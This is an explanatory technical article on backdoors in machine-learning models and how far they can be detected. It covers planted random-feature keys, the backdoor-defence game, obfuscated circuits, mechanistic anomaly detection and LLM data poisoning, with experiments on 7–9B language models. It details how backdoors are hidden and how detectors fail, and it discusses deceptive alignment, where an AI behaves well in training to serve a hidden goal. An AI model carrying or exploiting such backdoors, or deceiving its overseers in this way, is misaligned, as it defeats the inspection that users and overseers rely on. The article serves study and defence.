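If N were the same for every matrix, the two distributions would be identical. Some older cryptographic schemes have this symmetry and hide their secrets perfectly. Here N varies, but not by much. The proof compares the average of N² with the square of the average of N. When m is large and n is much larger still, the ratio is close to 1. The total variation distance between planted and honest matrices is then at most of the order of

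√((m/n) · log(n/m) + e^(−cm))

for some positive constant c. The later layers cannot increase this distance, because Snoogle trains them in the same way in both cases. The bound also limits any loss of accuracy.

When n = 20,000 and m = 1,000, n/m is 20 and there are 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ sign vectors. An honest matrix can be expected to have suitable ones as long as κ is at least a little above 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million). At κ = 2⁻¹⁹, the average number of suitable vectors is about 10²⁰³.

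The honestly trained network therefore has the same weakness. It contains an astronomical number of vectors as good as Snoogle's, and a tester with unlimited time would find plenty of them in either network. The malicious trainer differs from the honest one in knowing one of these vectors, rather than in having a distinctive model. In the pancake construction, by contrast, an honest network almost certainly has no direction like the key, so finding one would show that the network has a backdoor.

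### How hard is it to find such a vector?

Finding a sign vector that a random matrix compresses this much is called the symmetric binary perceptron problem. The best efficient method known, by Nikhil Bansal and Joel Spencer, reaches a κ of about √(m/n). For n/m = 20 that is 0.22, ignoring constants. The planted vector achieves about 2⁻²⁰, so the key holder's collisions are about 230,000 times tighter.

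Nobody has found a better method, though one might still exist. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025) connected the problem to lattices in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*. Starting from an arbitrary lattice, they draw very spread-out random points and record where each falls within its cell of the grid. If the points are spread out enough, these positions form an almost uniformly random matrix, whatever the lattice. Given a plus or minus sign for each column that makes the columns nearly cancel when added, they can calculate a lattice vector shorter than the ones they started with. A fast method for the perceptron problem would therefore solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. Bogdanov and colleagues identify the assumption as Learning With Errors, which also underlies much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers.

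The proof doesn't cover the whole range up to 0.22 at a fixed ratio such as 20. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) studies the range in between, for integer vectors as well as sign vectors. The table gives rough values for sign vectors with n = 20,000 and m = 1,000.

| κ | What is known |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.000001 | An honest matrix almost certainly has no such vector |
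| 0.000001 to 0.007 (1/√n) | Such vectors exist, and finding one is hard if lattice problems are |
| 0.007 to 0.22 | No efficient method is known, and there is evidence against a broad class of methods |
| Above 0.22 | Efficient methods find such vectors |

The evidence in the third row is the "overlap gap property", a feature of how the good vectors are arranged. It means that a method fails if small changes to the matrix cause only small changes in its answer, though a method without this stability could still succeed.

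Attackers may also use larger integers than Snoogle does. If entries range from −B to B, the efficient methods improve by a factor of about B. For B = 255, they reach roughly 0.0009, which cuts the key holder's lead from 230,000 to about 900.

These results concern honest matrices, but the attacker has a planted one. The two kinds of matrix are not close enough in total variation to show that an attack that succeeds once in a million attempts on planted matrices would also work on honest ones. The proof instead measures closeness by Rényi divergence, which implies that an attack that works with probability p on planted matrices works with probability at least about p² on honest ones. So if the attack's success probability on honest matrices must be negligible, p must be negligible too.

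### Backdoor strength

Let δ₀ be an output distance that the key holder can always achieve, and δ₁ one that no polynomial-time attacker without the key can achieve, except with negligible probability. Backdoor strength is δ₁/δ₀, and the backdoor is meaningful only if this exceeds 1. The lattice-based backdoor of 2022 falls short of that. For the new one, the strength is at least of the order of

α^d · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(½+ε) · γ^(d−1))

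Here d is the number of layers, α is the slope of the leaky ReLUs, γ limits how unevenly a later layer may stretch different directions, and ε is any small positive number. The term 2^(n/m) comes from the planted vector, and everything else reduces the guarantee.

In the running example, 2²⁰ is about a million and √n · √m is about 4,500, so the guaranteed strength is around 230 before counting the leaky ReLUs. Each layer with slope 0.01 then divides it by 100. After two layers it is 0.02, and the theorem guarantees nothing. An attacker may still be unable to match the key holder, because 230 is only the proved figure, and the figure based on known search methods is 230,000. But the theorem needs much heavier compression to guarantee anything for a deep network. Bogdanov and colleagues give the example of m = √n. With a million inputs and m = 1,000, 2^(n/m) is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which remains very large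 even after 30 layers have each divided it by 100.

No ordinary computer stores weights precisely enough for that. The standard 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits, and rounding to it changes the inner products with z by about 2⁻²⁵ of their normal size. In a common 16-bit format with 8 significant binary digits, the change is about 2⁻⁹. The theorem assumes as many digits as necessary. A trainer might be able to plant the key directly in rounded weights, but the proof doesn't cover this.

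### A test that does slightly better than guessing

Snoogle's procedure removes nearly all of each row's variation along z, which makes the weights slightly too small overall. If the bank adds up the squares of the first-layer weights, the total averages mn for an honest layer and about m less for a planted one. With n = 20,000 and m = 1,000, the averages are 20,000,000 and 19,999,000. The standard deviation is about 6,300, so the difference is easy to miss. If half the models were backdoored, the best test based on this total would classify 53 per cent of models correctly, an advantage of about 0.06.

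Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the advantage of this test is on the order of √(m/n), so their upper bound is tight up to a logarithmic factor. In the example, a rough calculation from the proof's formula puts the limit on any test's advantage at about 0.11. Snoogle has to quadruple n/m to halve the advantage.

An advantage of 0.06 is not negligible, so the backdoor fails the strict definition of white-box undetectability. The pancake construction meets that definition but is not statistically undetectable, so neither guarantee implies the other. The backdoor is also easier to detect for anyone who can inspect many models. Across 400 first layers of this size from Snoogle, the average sum of squares would be about three standard deviations too low.

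A simpler precaution is also possible because the first layer isn't trained. The bank can draw that layer's random weights itself, send them to Snoogle and check that they come back unchanged. This is an especially easy case of the safeguard that Alam and Saalmann describe, in which an honest party supplies the random numbers.

### What the experiments tested

Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Their network turns each picture's 784 pixels into an embedding, beginning with a frozen layer of 256 rows. A simple classifier applied to the embeddings was about 89 per cent accurate, compared with at most 84 per cent for purely linear models, so a network that meets the three conditions can still learn something useful. The researchers then added a scaled-up key to a picture of an ankle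 boot. The altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than a different ankle boot's embedding was. To keep the altered pixels within range, they first had to make all the pictures greyer, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5 per cent.

They report that they can bring the colliding embeddings orders of magnitude closer than those of other pictures in the same category, depending on how much undetectability they require. That requirement is a significant limit here because, with n/m only about 3, honest matrices have no sign vector that shrinks distances much more than tenfold. A key that shrank them further would be a distinctive feature of the model, and a tester with unlimited time could find it. They leave the actual total variation distance for future work.

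They also tested how well someone without the key could find collisions in a single layer with n = 100. One method picks the column of A with the smallest norm, which amounts to changing one coordinate of the input. The other two methods come from the 2025 paper. Cool goes through the columns one at a time, and KernelRound finds a fractional solution to Av = 0 and keeps only the signs. The table gives the length of Az, scaled so that it is about √m for an ordinary sign vector. The last column is a rough estimate of the best a planted key could do if honest matrices also had to contain vectors like it.

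| m | Planted key | Smallest column | Cool, best of 100 runs | KernelRound, best of 100 runs | Key at the statistical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

The planted keys beat the best search by a factor of 190 to 390 million. Bogdanov and colleagues round this to a strength of about 10⁹ and suggest that their theorem is conservative. But these keys are far too strong to be statistically undetectable. At the statistical limit, the key would be about 13 times better than the best search for m = 10, no better for m = 20 and worse for m = 30. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds for such small κ. They think it plausible that only inefficient tests could detect the stronger keys, but leave the question open.

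The lattice method LLL is the natural tool for finding an exceptionally good key. In trials with n up to 50 and n/m = 10/3, it failed as long as κ was at least 10^(−m/3). The researchers expect rounding errors to defeat it beyond n = 50, but these errors give little protection because an attacker can calculate with more digits. The researchers also ran a standard test of normality on the rows of a planted matrix and found nothing unusual, but a test that ignores the order of the weights in each row would be unlikely to detect a secret pattern of signs.

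### Proving who trained a model

An honest trainer could use the same key, z, to prove ownership. The trainer publishes the model, keeps z secret, and reveals it if someone disputes who made the model. Anyone can then verify the claim by running the model on an input of all zeros and on z, and checking that the outputs are nearly equal. If the lattice assumption holds, nobody else can produce a vector that passes this test. Unlike the signature watermarks of Ngo and colleagues, this scheme doesn't add a verification routine to the network that a thief could delete.

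Once the owner has revealed z, anyone can repeat the proof. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince others that the owner knows a suitable vector without revealing it. They expect this to be practical because the check is simple.

The theorem covers only the model exactly as published. A thief with the weights can choose a new sign vector and apply Snoogle's third step to the stolen first layer. With n = 20,000, this changes each weight by about 0.007 and the layer's output on a typical input by less than 1 per cent. The thief then has a valid proof for the altered copy. The same change raises κ for the owner's vector to around 0.007, so a strict verifier would accept the thief's claim and reject the owner's. A more lenient verifier would accept both, and the parties would need a dated record to show whose version came first.

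Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that other random compressing layers would work as well as Gaussian ones, but they have not proved it. Their method also cannot plant a key in a network whose first layer has been trained. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* deals with finished image classifiers, but its guarantee holds only against testers with limited computing power. Nobody has yet shown how to plant a statistically undetectable backdoor in trained layers.

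## Recognising a trigger at the moment it arrives

So far, the inspectors have mostly had a model but no trigger. A bank using its classifier is in a better position because any trigger a customer submits is in its files. The bank needs to judge only that one application, although nobody has told it which one it is.

Searching a model for triggers can be extremely hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers triggers that are small patches of fixed pixel values, each forcing a chosen label whatever the rest of the picture shows. Deciding whether a ReLU network has such a patch is as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems about whether some choice works against every possible response. Even confirming that a given patch works means ruling out every picture on which it might fail. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't by itself help an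 attacker, and a bank that already has the suspicious picture doesn't need to decide whether such a patch exists.

### A game with one function and one input

Christiano and colleagues describe the bank's new task as a game. They fix a class of functions that return 0 or 1 on n-bit inputs, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from the class.
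2. Chance draws the trigger, x′, from D.
3. The attacker looks at x′ and chooses a backdoored function f̃ from the same class. It must disagree with f on x′, but on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input x, or f̃ with x′. The defender must say which.

The defender sees the function's full description and can draw labelled examples from it. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. A defender who guesses wins half the time. A class is defendable to the extent that some method lets the defender win reliably against every attacker, and the results below give the values of ε for which this is possible.

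In the bank example, Snoogle has already finished an honest classifier when a random customer offers to pay for an approval. Snoogle may change the classifier to approve this customer, but it may not change the application. In the profile-cleaning service, Snoogle edited the applications instead, and one key worked for every customer. The signature backdoor would lose this game because a random application carries no valid signature, so the backdoored classifier would agree with the honest one on x′, which the rules forbid.

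A defence can therefore win the game without catching Snoogle's earlier triggers. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies a related contest in which the attacker chooses the inputs, and notes that the random trigger makes defence easier in this respect.

### Why chance must draw the trigger second

If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that disagree on one rare input and call either one the original function, f. The defender would have no basis for preferring one to the other. Drawing the trigger at random does not solve this if the attacker sees it before choosing f.

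Christiano and colleagues show this with functions that return 1 on a single n-bit string and 0 on all others, taking D to be uniform. Suppose n = 3 and the randomly drawn trigger is 101. The attacker uses the function that returns 1 on 101 as the original, draws another string at random, say 010, and uses the function that returns 1 on 010 as the backdoored one. The two functions disagree on the trigger, as the rules require, and on 010, but agree on every other string. For n-bit strings, they disagree on a fraction 2/2ⁿ of inputs.

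Honest and backdoored pairs now both consist of a function marked at a random string and an unrelated random input. In the backdoored example, the mark is 010 and the input is 101. If the second string happens to equal the trigger, the attacker starts from a different original function. This makes the two distributions identical, so no detector can do better than random guessing, even with unlimited computing power. The attacker has, in effect, removed a backdoor from the original function instead of planting one. The two cases differ only in the order in which the attacker made the choices, and that order can't be recovered from either pair.

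In the proper order, the attacker commits to the function marked at 101 before the trigger 110 is drawn at random. The attacker then has to use the function marked at 110, because no other function in the class returns 1 there. The defender can reject whenever the function returns 1 on the given input. With 20-bit strings, this test fails about once in a million games.

### Defence with unlimited computing power

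How small ε must be depends on how flexible the class is. Flexibility is usually measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of labels. The marked functions have VC dimension 1 because they can give any single input either label, but none of them returns 1 on two inputs.

Christiano and colleagues prove that for a class of VC dimension d, the best defender loses with probability proportional to dε, up to constant factors, until that probability reaches one half. Defence is therefore reliable exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

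The following attack shows that no defender can do better. The attacker picks d inputs on which every combination of labels is possible, gives one of them nearly all the probability and each of the others ε, and labels these rare inputs at random. If a rare input is drawn, the attacker flips only that input's label. The labels are still random after the flip, so the defender can only guess whether the label was flipped, and loses half of these games. The defender's chance of winning is therefore at most 1 − ½(d − 1)ε.

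The defender's method is to learn a new function from the old one. In the bank's case:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) typical applications and label them with the delivered classifier.
2. From these examples alone, predict the label of the application in question.
3. Repeat with fresh samples many times and take a majority vote.
4. Reject the application if the vote disagrees with the classifier's answer.

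This works because the backdoor alters the original classifier's answers on so few applications that each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of including an altered answer. A sample with no altered answers shows only the original's behaviour, so the prediction learned from it is a guess at the original's answer. A larger sample would improve the learning but would be more likely to include altered answers. The vote makes up for the samples that do include them.

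When d = 100 and ε is one in a million, each sample contains 200,000 examples. With a few thousand repetitions, the defender wins at least 99.85 per cent of games, and no method can guarantee more than 99.995 per cent.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which produced the game, says in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights. For a network with a million weights, the theorem therefore guarantees a better result than guessing when the altered share is below about one in 30 million. But the prediction method in the proof takes exponential time.

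Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defender who, instead of relearning the function, draws a random function from the neighbourhood of the delivered one and compares the two functions' answers. The probability of drawing a function falls exponentially with the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the delivered one. The defender's probability of losing rises by only a logarithmic factor. They think this method could take less computation in practice, because a defender could approximate it by adding random noise to a network's weights.

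### Learning as an efficient defence

A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random labelled examples to find, with high probability, a rule with an error rate as low as the user requests. Replacing the exponential-time algorithm with such a learner makes the defence run in polynomial time. Efficiently learnable classes are therefore efficiently defendable, provided that ε is below some inverse polynomial in the input length.

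The converse is false, because a class of functions can be defendable without being efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues start with 2ⁿ functions whose answers are all random, which no polynomial-time algorithm can learn. They then let each function have one input whose answer is set by hand, and the function's description includes that input. An attacker can use this special case to plant a backdoor, but a defender can catch it by checking whether an input matches the one in the description.

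This example is contrived, and it requires either an exponentially large lookup table or a shared source of random answers that everyone can query. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions, which imitate random ones with short programs, would also work, but two different keys might produce functions too similar for their proof to apply.

### Circuits that hide one altered answer

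If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The attack uses a pseudorandom function with a secret key K, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The key holder can "puncture" the key at one input. The punctured key computes the function at every other input but gives no usable information about the output at that one. Cryptographers can build such functions from any one-way function.

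The attacker builds the original function f by obfuscating a circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with key K. The attacker punctures K at a randomly drawn input x′. The backdoored function f̃ is an obfuscated circuit that uses the punctured key everywhere except at x′, where it returns the opposite of the correct bit. So f and f̃ differ on one input out of 2ⁿ.

The proof links the honest pair (f, x) to the backdoored pair (f̃, x′) in three steps:

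1. **From (f, x) to (f, x′).** Both inputs are random and independent of f, so the two pairs have the same distribution.
2. **From (f, x′) to (g, x′).** Here g is an obfuscated circuit that contains the punctured key and the correct bit for x′. It computes the same function as f. If the circuits have equal size, iO guarantees that no efficient detector can tell them apart.
3. **From (g, x′) to (f̃, x′).** These circuits differ only in the stored bit, which is correct in g and wrong in f̃. A detector that noticed the difference could distinguish the correct bit from a random one using only the punctured key, and puncturing makes that infeasible.

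A polynomial-time defender therefore does only negligibly better than guessing, even with the full circuit and the trigger. The flip test that exposed the toy backdoor's triggers doesn't work here, because neighbouring inputs have unrelated answers even in the honest function. Comparing the trigger with a stock of ordinary inputs doesn't help either. Since f̃ looks like f, the pair (f̃, x) for an ordinary input x looks like (f, x), which the proof has already shown to look like (f̃, x′).

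This guarantee is stronger than the one for the obfuscated classifier of Kalavasis and colleagues, which covered only testers who have no trigger. But it applies to a function whose outputs look random, which would be useless for deciding on loans. The theorem shows that no single efficient detector works for every polynomial-size circuit, but one could still exist for the classifiers that people train.

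### Checking the depth of a leaf

A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and goes left or right depending on its value, until it reaches a leaf that holds the label. Christiano and colleagues show that a defender can protect small trees by counting how many different bits the tree checks before reaching a leaf. Their proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants to be right 99 per cent of the time. The defender rejects an input if the tree checks 17 or more different bits on the way to its leaf. A random honest input reaches any given leaf of this kind with probability at most 2⁻¹⁷, or about 0.0000076. Even if all 1,000 leaves were that deep, the defender would reject honest inputs less than 1 per cent of the time.

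The rule catches triggers because the backdoored tree must check unusually many bits on the trigger if the attacker is to change the answer for very few inputs. The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. If the original tree checks a bits on the trigger and the backdoored tree checks b, these inputs make up a share of at least 2^−(a+b). The proof requires ε to be below one in 10 billion, so a + b must be at least 34. The trigger is random, so the original tree almost always checks at most 16 bits, and the backdoored tree must then check at least 18.

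The check takes about as long as classifying the input once. The defender can also query a decision tree on inputs of their choice and learn it with an efficient algorithm, but such algorithms generally need at least as many queries as there are input bits.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it uses the way the function computed its answer. The depth check is mechanistic in this sense, and it never runs the tree on any other input. Christiano and colleagues hoped to find similar defences for Boolean formulas. For example, a defender might check whether a random input would rarely produce the combination of bits entering each gate.

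Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. The honest formula is "x₄ and x₃". The backdoored one, for four inputs, is

((x₁ or (x₄ and x₂)) and x₂ or (x₄ and x₃)) and x₃

The four-input formula differs from "x₄ and x₃" only on 1110. For n inputs, the same pattern produces a formula that differs from "xₙ and xₙ₋₁" only when every input is 1 except the last. Yet on random inputs, every gate receives each possible combination of bits at least one time in eight. The backdoor is triggered in the rare case where a running total stays at 1 throughout while xₙ is 0, and no single gate receives both of those values. Rewriting the formula as "(x₁ and x₂ and … and xₙ₋₁) or (xₙ and xₙ₋₁)" exposes the backdoor, because the first bracket is true for only one random input in 2ⁿ⁻¹. A mechanistic defence may therefore have to simplify a formula before inspecting it, and nobody has shown how to do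 this in general.

Christiano and colleagues leave open whether circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth, which are equivalent to polynomial-size formulas, are efficiently defendable. If finding cube roots modulo a product of two unknown primes is hard (a problem closely related to breaking RSA), these circuits are not efficiently learnable, so learning can't provide the defence. The obfuscation attack doesn't rule out a defence, because an obfuscated shallow circuit may no longer be shallow. A defence would make these circuits the first natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

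### Did the answer arise in the usual way?

ARC had been working on mechanistic defences since 2022, when its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* set out the broader problem of determining whether a model produced an output for the same reason that normally produces outputs like it. The test concerns how the model handled the input, because an input can look strange but affect the model in an ordinary way, or the reverse.

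The main example is a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour, and in all the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. Then a thief swaps it for a perfect fake between two frames. The pictures stay the same, but the usual explanation no longer applies, because light is no longer reflecting off the same stable object. If researchers could write down the usual explanation in terms of the model's weights, they could check whether it still accounts for a new prediction.

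A real model may make the same prediction for many reasons, and researchers may not know which of them are innocent. ARC proposes setting an upper limit on how often tampering could have occurred in training. If the limit is 1 per cent, any set of reasons that explains at least 99 per cent of cases might be the complete innocent set. Suppose three reasons account for 95, 4.9 and 0.1 per cent of cases. The two most common reasons together explain more than 99 per cent, so the method flags any input that only the rarest reason explains. With a limit of 5 per cent, the most common reason alone would be enough, so the method would also flag inputs that only the 4.9 per cent reason explains, even if that reason were harmless.

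ARC uses backdoor trigger detection as a test case because researchers know that a backdoored model contains two mechanisms and can check the detector's results. ARC expected detecting a trigger to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor without seeing an attack.

False alarms are a serious difficulty. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in training, and the model later devises a clever way to stop a thief, the diamond stays on camera for a new reason, which the detector may flag as readily as tampering. ARC suggested using several sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate. Stopping the thief affects both readings by keeping the diamond in place, whereas a thief who takes it has to tamper with each sensor to hide the theft. At the time, ARC had no working method for finding the explanations needed to tell these cases apart.

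Two mechanisms may also be different even though no efficient procedure can tell them apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* takes its best example from probabilistic primality tests. The Fermat test checks whether xⁿ leaves the same remainder as x when divided by n. Every prime n passes for every x, but the composite number 561 (3 × 11 × 17) also does, by a kind of coincidence. Other efficient tests recognise 561 as composite, so this case only illustrates what two efficiently indistinguishable mechanisms might look like.

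ARC studies backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well when there are signs that it is in training and badly when there are none. The game's random trigger is a poor model of this, because a deceptive system's own reasoning would determine when it misbehaved. ARC also doubts that relearning would help, since the new model might be deceptive for the same reasons as the old one. Even a perfect test for unusual reasons behind a system's behaviour could miss one that had behaved well only to serve a hidden goal, because its later misbehaviour would serve the same goal.

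### Detectors tested on trained networks

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when a prompt named a character like Alice and to use a faulty rule when it named one like Bob. They trained detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions with new names.

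The researchers scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random anomalous input as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No detector worked across all models and tasks. One of the better ones, which also had access to the unlabelled test questions, averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, average scores were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

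In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use an approach similar to the neighbourhood sampling of Christiano and colleagues. They make many slightly altered copies of a model's weights. For each copy, they measure the loss on a set of trusted examples and on the new input, treating the original model's answer as correct. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism in the model, such as one that recognises an aeroplane's wings, their losses should rise and fall together across the copies. The detector flags the new input if its losses do not rise and fall with those of any trusted example.

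On a standard collection of backdoored image classifiers, their method averaged 0.93 on a score where 0.5 means a defence changes nothing and 1 means it stops a fully successful attack without losing accuracy. The best existing defence averaged 0.83. When the attacker had altered only 0.1 per cent of the training data, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

In one language model, the trigger was a user biography that implied the user was a software engineer. Keenan and colleagues' detector scored 0.98 on the measure that Johnston and colleagues used, while the next best method scored 0.76. It also scored 1.00 on a model trained to make triggers look normal in its internal activations.

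These image results somewhat overstate how well the detector would work in practice, because Keenan and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave it the best score on each test. They did the same for competing runtime detectors. A bank that doesn't know which inputs are triggers couldn't choose a cut-off this way, so they suggest setting it by the rate of false alarms on trusted examples. The method also takes more computation than detectors that run the model once, and it needs examples on which the client trusts the model's internal workings as well as its answers.

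The backdoors in these tests all came from ordinary training on altered or specially designed data. Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor must rely mainly on weights that can change without affecting normal answers. That may be true of a signature routine, but not of the random Fourier features backdoor, which uses the same units for triggers and honest applications.

A trigger for that backdoor reverses both the features and the answer. The two reversals cancel when a detector measures each input's loss against the classifier's own answer, so the trigger and the original application have practically the same loss for any choice of output weights. A detector that varied only those weights would give the trigger practically the same score as the original. Varying the first layer as well might expose the trigger, because its large coordinates magnify any change to that layer.

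### From reading the weights to watching the training

In 2022, ARC argued that a model's behaviour should be explainable from its weights and inputs, without reference to how it was trained. The circuit theorem shows why such an explanation may be infeasible to find. But a defender who had the attacker's original key K could compute the correct answer at x′ and expose the backdoor at once. ARC therefore proposed a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation, as a stand-in for observing training.

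By 2026 this had become part of ARC's main plan. In an overview on ARC's blog, one researcher gives a personal account of the plan and describes monitoring training and recording new structure as it forms in the weights. The researcher believes detectors need this to withstand an adversary, because a finished model might be obfuscated. The researcher also lists mechanistic anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner", and reports that nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

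Finding explanations is still the main difficulty. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. The other is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, and he gives this less than even odds. ARC had already noted in 2024 that some weights may have no explanation except that training tuned them to match an average, as with the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess.

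Christiano thinks ARC has about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

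## Backdoors installed through poisoned training data

The cryptographic backdoors described so far require the attacker to control the weights, the program or the random numbers used in training. Many attackers control much less. Suppose Snoogle is honest but buys some of its training records from a dishonest supplier, who adds applications with a hidden pattern and labels them all "approve". Gu and colleagues planted their bright-pixel backdoor this way. A bank that has seen such a simple pattern can block it, so the supplier would prefer a trigger condition that allows endless new triggers and that nobody else can work out.

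*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor cannot be cryptographically undetectable if the condition that triggers it reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples and the defender has as many labelled examples as the attacker used.

### Six ways into a model

Kaneko distinguishes six channels through which information about a trigger condition can enter a model.

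| Channel | Example | Can it keep the condition secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | The bright-pixel digits | Not from a defender with enough labelled examples |
| Training inputs optimised against the condition | No known cryptographic example | The theorem doesn't rule it out |
| Random numbers used in training | The random Fourier features backdoor | Yes, if lattice problems are hard |
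| Weights set directly | The language-model backdoor of Draguns and colleagues | It can, under cryptographic assumptions |
| A secret supplied along with the input | A key in the model's standing instructions | No, because the defender can read it |
| An outside service | A remote server that checks signatures | Yes, but the client can cut the connection |

The theorem covers the first and fifth channels. It allows the attacker to run the training and choose a source of inputs rich in triggers. But the training inputs must come from the same source as the inputs later used to evaluate the backdoor, and only the labels may depend on the condition.

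### Planting a condition means learning it

A backdoor counts as installed if the model misbehaves on nearly all new triggers and on hardly any other inputs. The second requirement is needed because a model that misbehaved on everything would meet the first without distinguishing triggers from other inputs.

Suppose a training procedure takes 10,000 examples, each labelled "trigger" or "not a trigger", and returns a model that misbehaves on 95 per cent of new triggers and 2 per cent of other inputs. Training the model and then checking whether it misbehaves on a new input predicts whether that input is a trigger, with an error rate of at most 5 per cent. Together, these two steps are therefore a learning algorithm for the trigger condition. Anyone with 10,000 labelled examples from the same source can run it too, and can expect a predictor about as accurate as the attacker's.

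If an efficient algorithm can learn the trigger condition, the defender can reconstruct it with no more examples than the attacker used. Otherwise, no efficient poisoning procedure can install the condition, because a successful procedure would itself be an efficient algorithm for learning it. A secret key doesn't change this. The supplier could use a keyed pseudorandom function to decide which applications are triggers, but Snoogle's training would then have to learn that function from examples, which pseudorandom functions are designed to make infeasible.

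The obfuscated-circuit attack by Christiano and colleagues avoids this obstacle because the attacker writes the backdoored function directly, whereas a poisoning attacker has to get training to produce it.

Someone who reconstructs a backdoor's condition can recognise triggers but not necessarily make them. For some signature schemes, a training procedure written for the purpose could calculate the verification key from a few signed examples and build it into the model. A defender with the same examples could also calculate the key and use it to reject every signed input, but only the attacker could sign new inputs.

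The proof also assumes an efficient way to tell whether the backdoor has activated on a given input. A defender who has both this test and the delivered model can run the model on an input to check whether it is a trigger, so they don't need labelled examples, however the attacker planted the backdoor. For such a defender, the more useful part of the result is the limit on what poisoning can install.

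### An easy secret and a hard one

Kaneko tested the two cases on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. A list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. A learner can find that position by checking all 16. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. Half of all lists were triggers in both versions.

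The attacker fine-tuned each model to give a fixed hostile response to triggers. The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on the same number of labelled examples to classify lists as triggers or non-triggers. The table shows results with 10,000 poisoned triggers. The attacker's accuracy is the average of the share of triggers that worked and the share of other lists that the model handled normally, so 50 per cent is chance for both sides.

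| Secret | Model | Triggers that worked | Other lists that misfired | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One position | Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 5% | 91% | 91% |
| One position | Llama-3-8B | 83% | 5% | 89% | 86% |
| One position | Mistral-7B | 81% | 9% | 86% | 85% |
| One position | Gemma-2-9B | 92% | 4% | 94% | 93% |
| 16 random weights | Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 11% | 51% | 48% |
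| 16 random weights | Llama-3-8B | 30% | 30% | 50% | 51% |
| 16 random weights | Mistral-7B | 8% | 8% | 50% | 51% |
| 16 random weights | Gemma-2-9B | 21% | 19% | 51% | 50% |

For the easy secret, both sides improved as the number of examples grew. With 100 poisoned triggers, Qwen's attacker and defender reached 58 and 57 per cent, and with 1,000 they reached 79 and 76 per cent. For the hard secret, neither side did better than chance with any number of examples. The attacker's models still classified 82 to 87 per cent of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of them without finding the rule.

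Recovering the random weights is a version of a lattice problem, but cryptographers rely on that problem being hard only when there are far more than 16 weights. With 16 weights, Kaneko relies on the narrower fact that gradient-based training fails on such conditions. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker and a defender who use the same learning method both fail, but it does not show that every defender would fail.

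A second experiment measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to get their error rate down to 5 per cent. An input met the trigger condition if it contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko tried sample sizes of 30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000. For every k, the attacker's typical number was either equal to the defender's or one step lower, which is about a third as many. The defender in this experiment trained a model to answer yes or no, while the defender in the proof would match the attacker exactly by rerunning the attack.

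Three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers, gave similar results. The attackers' average accuracies were 86, 79 and 90 per cent, and the defenders' were 84, 80 and 88 per cent.

### Where would the defender get triggers?

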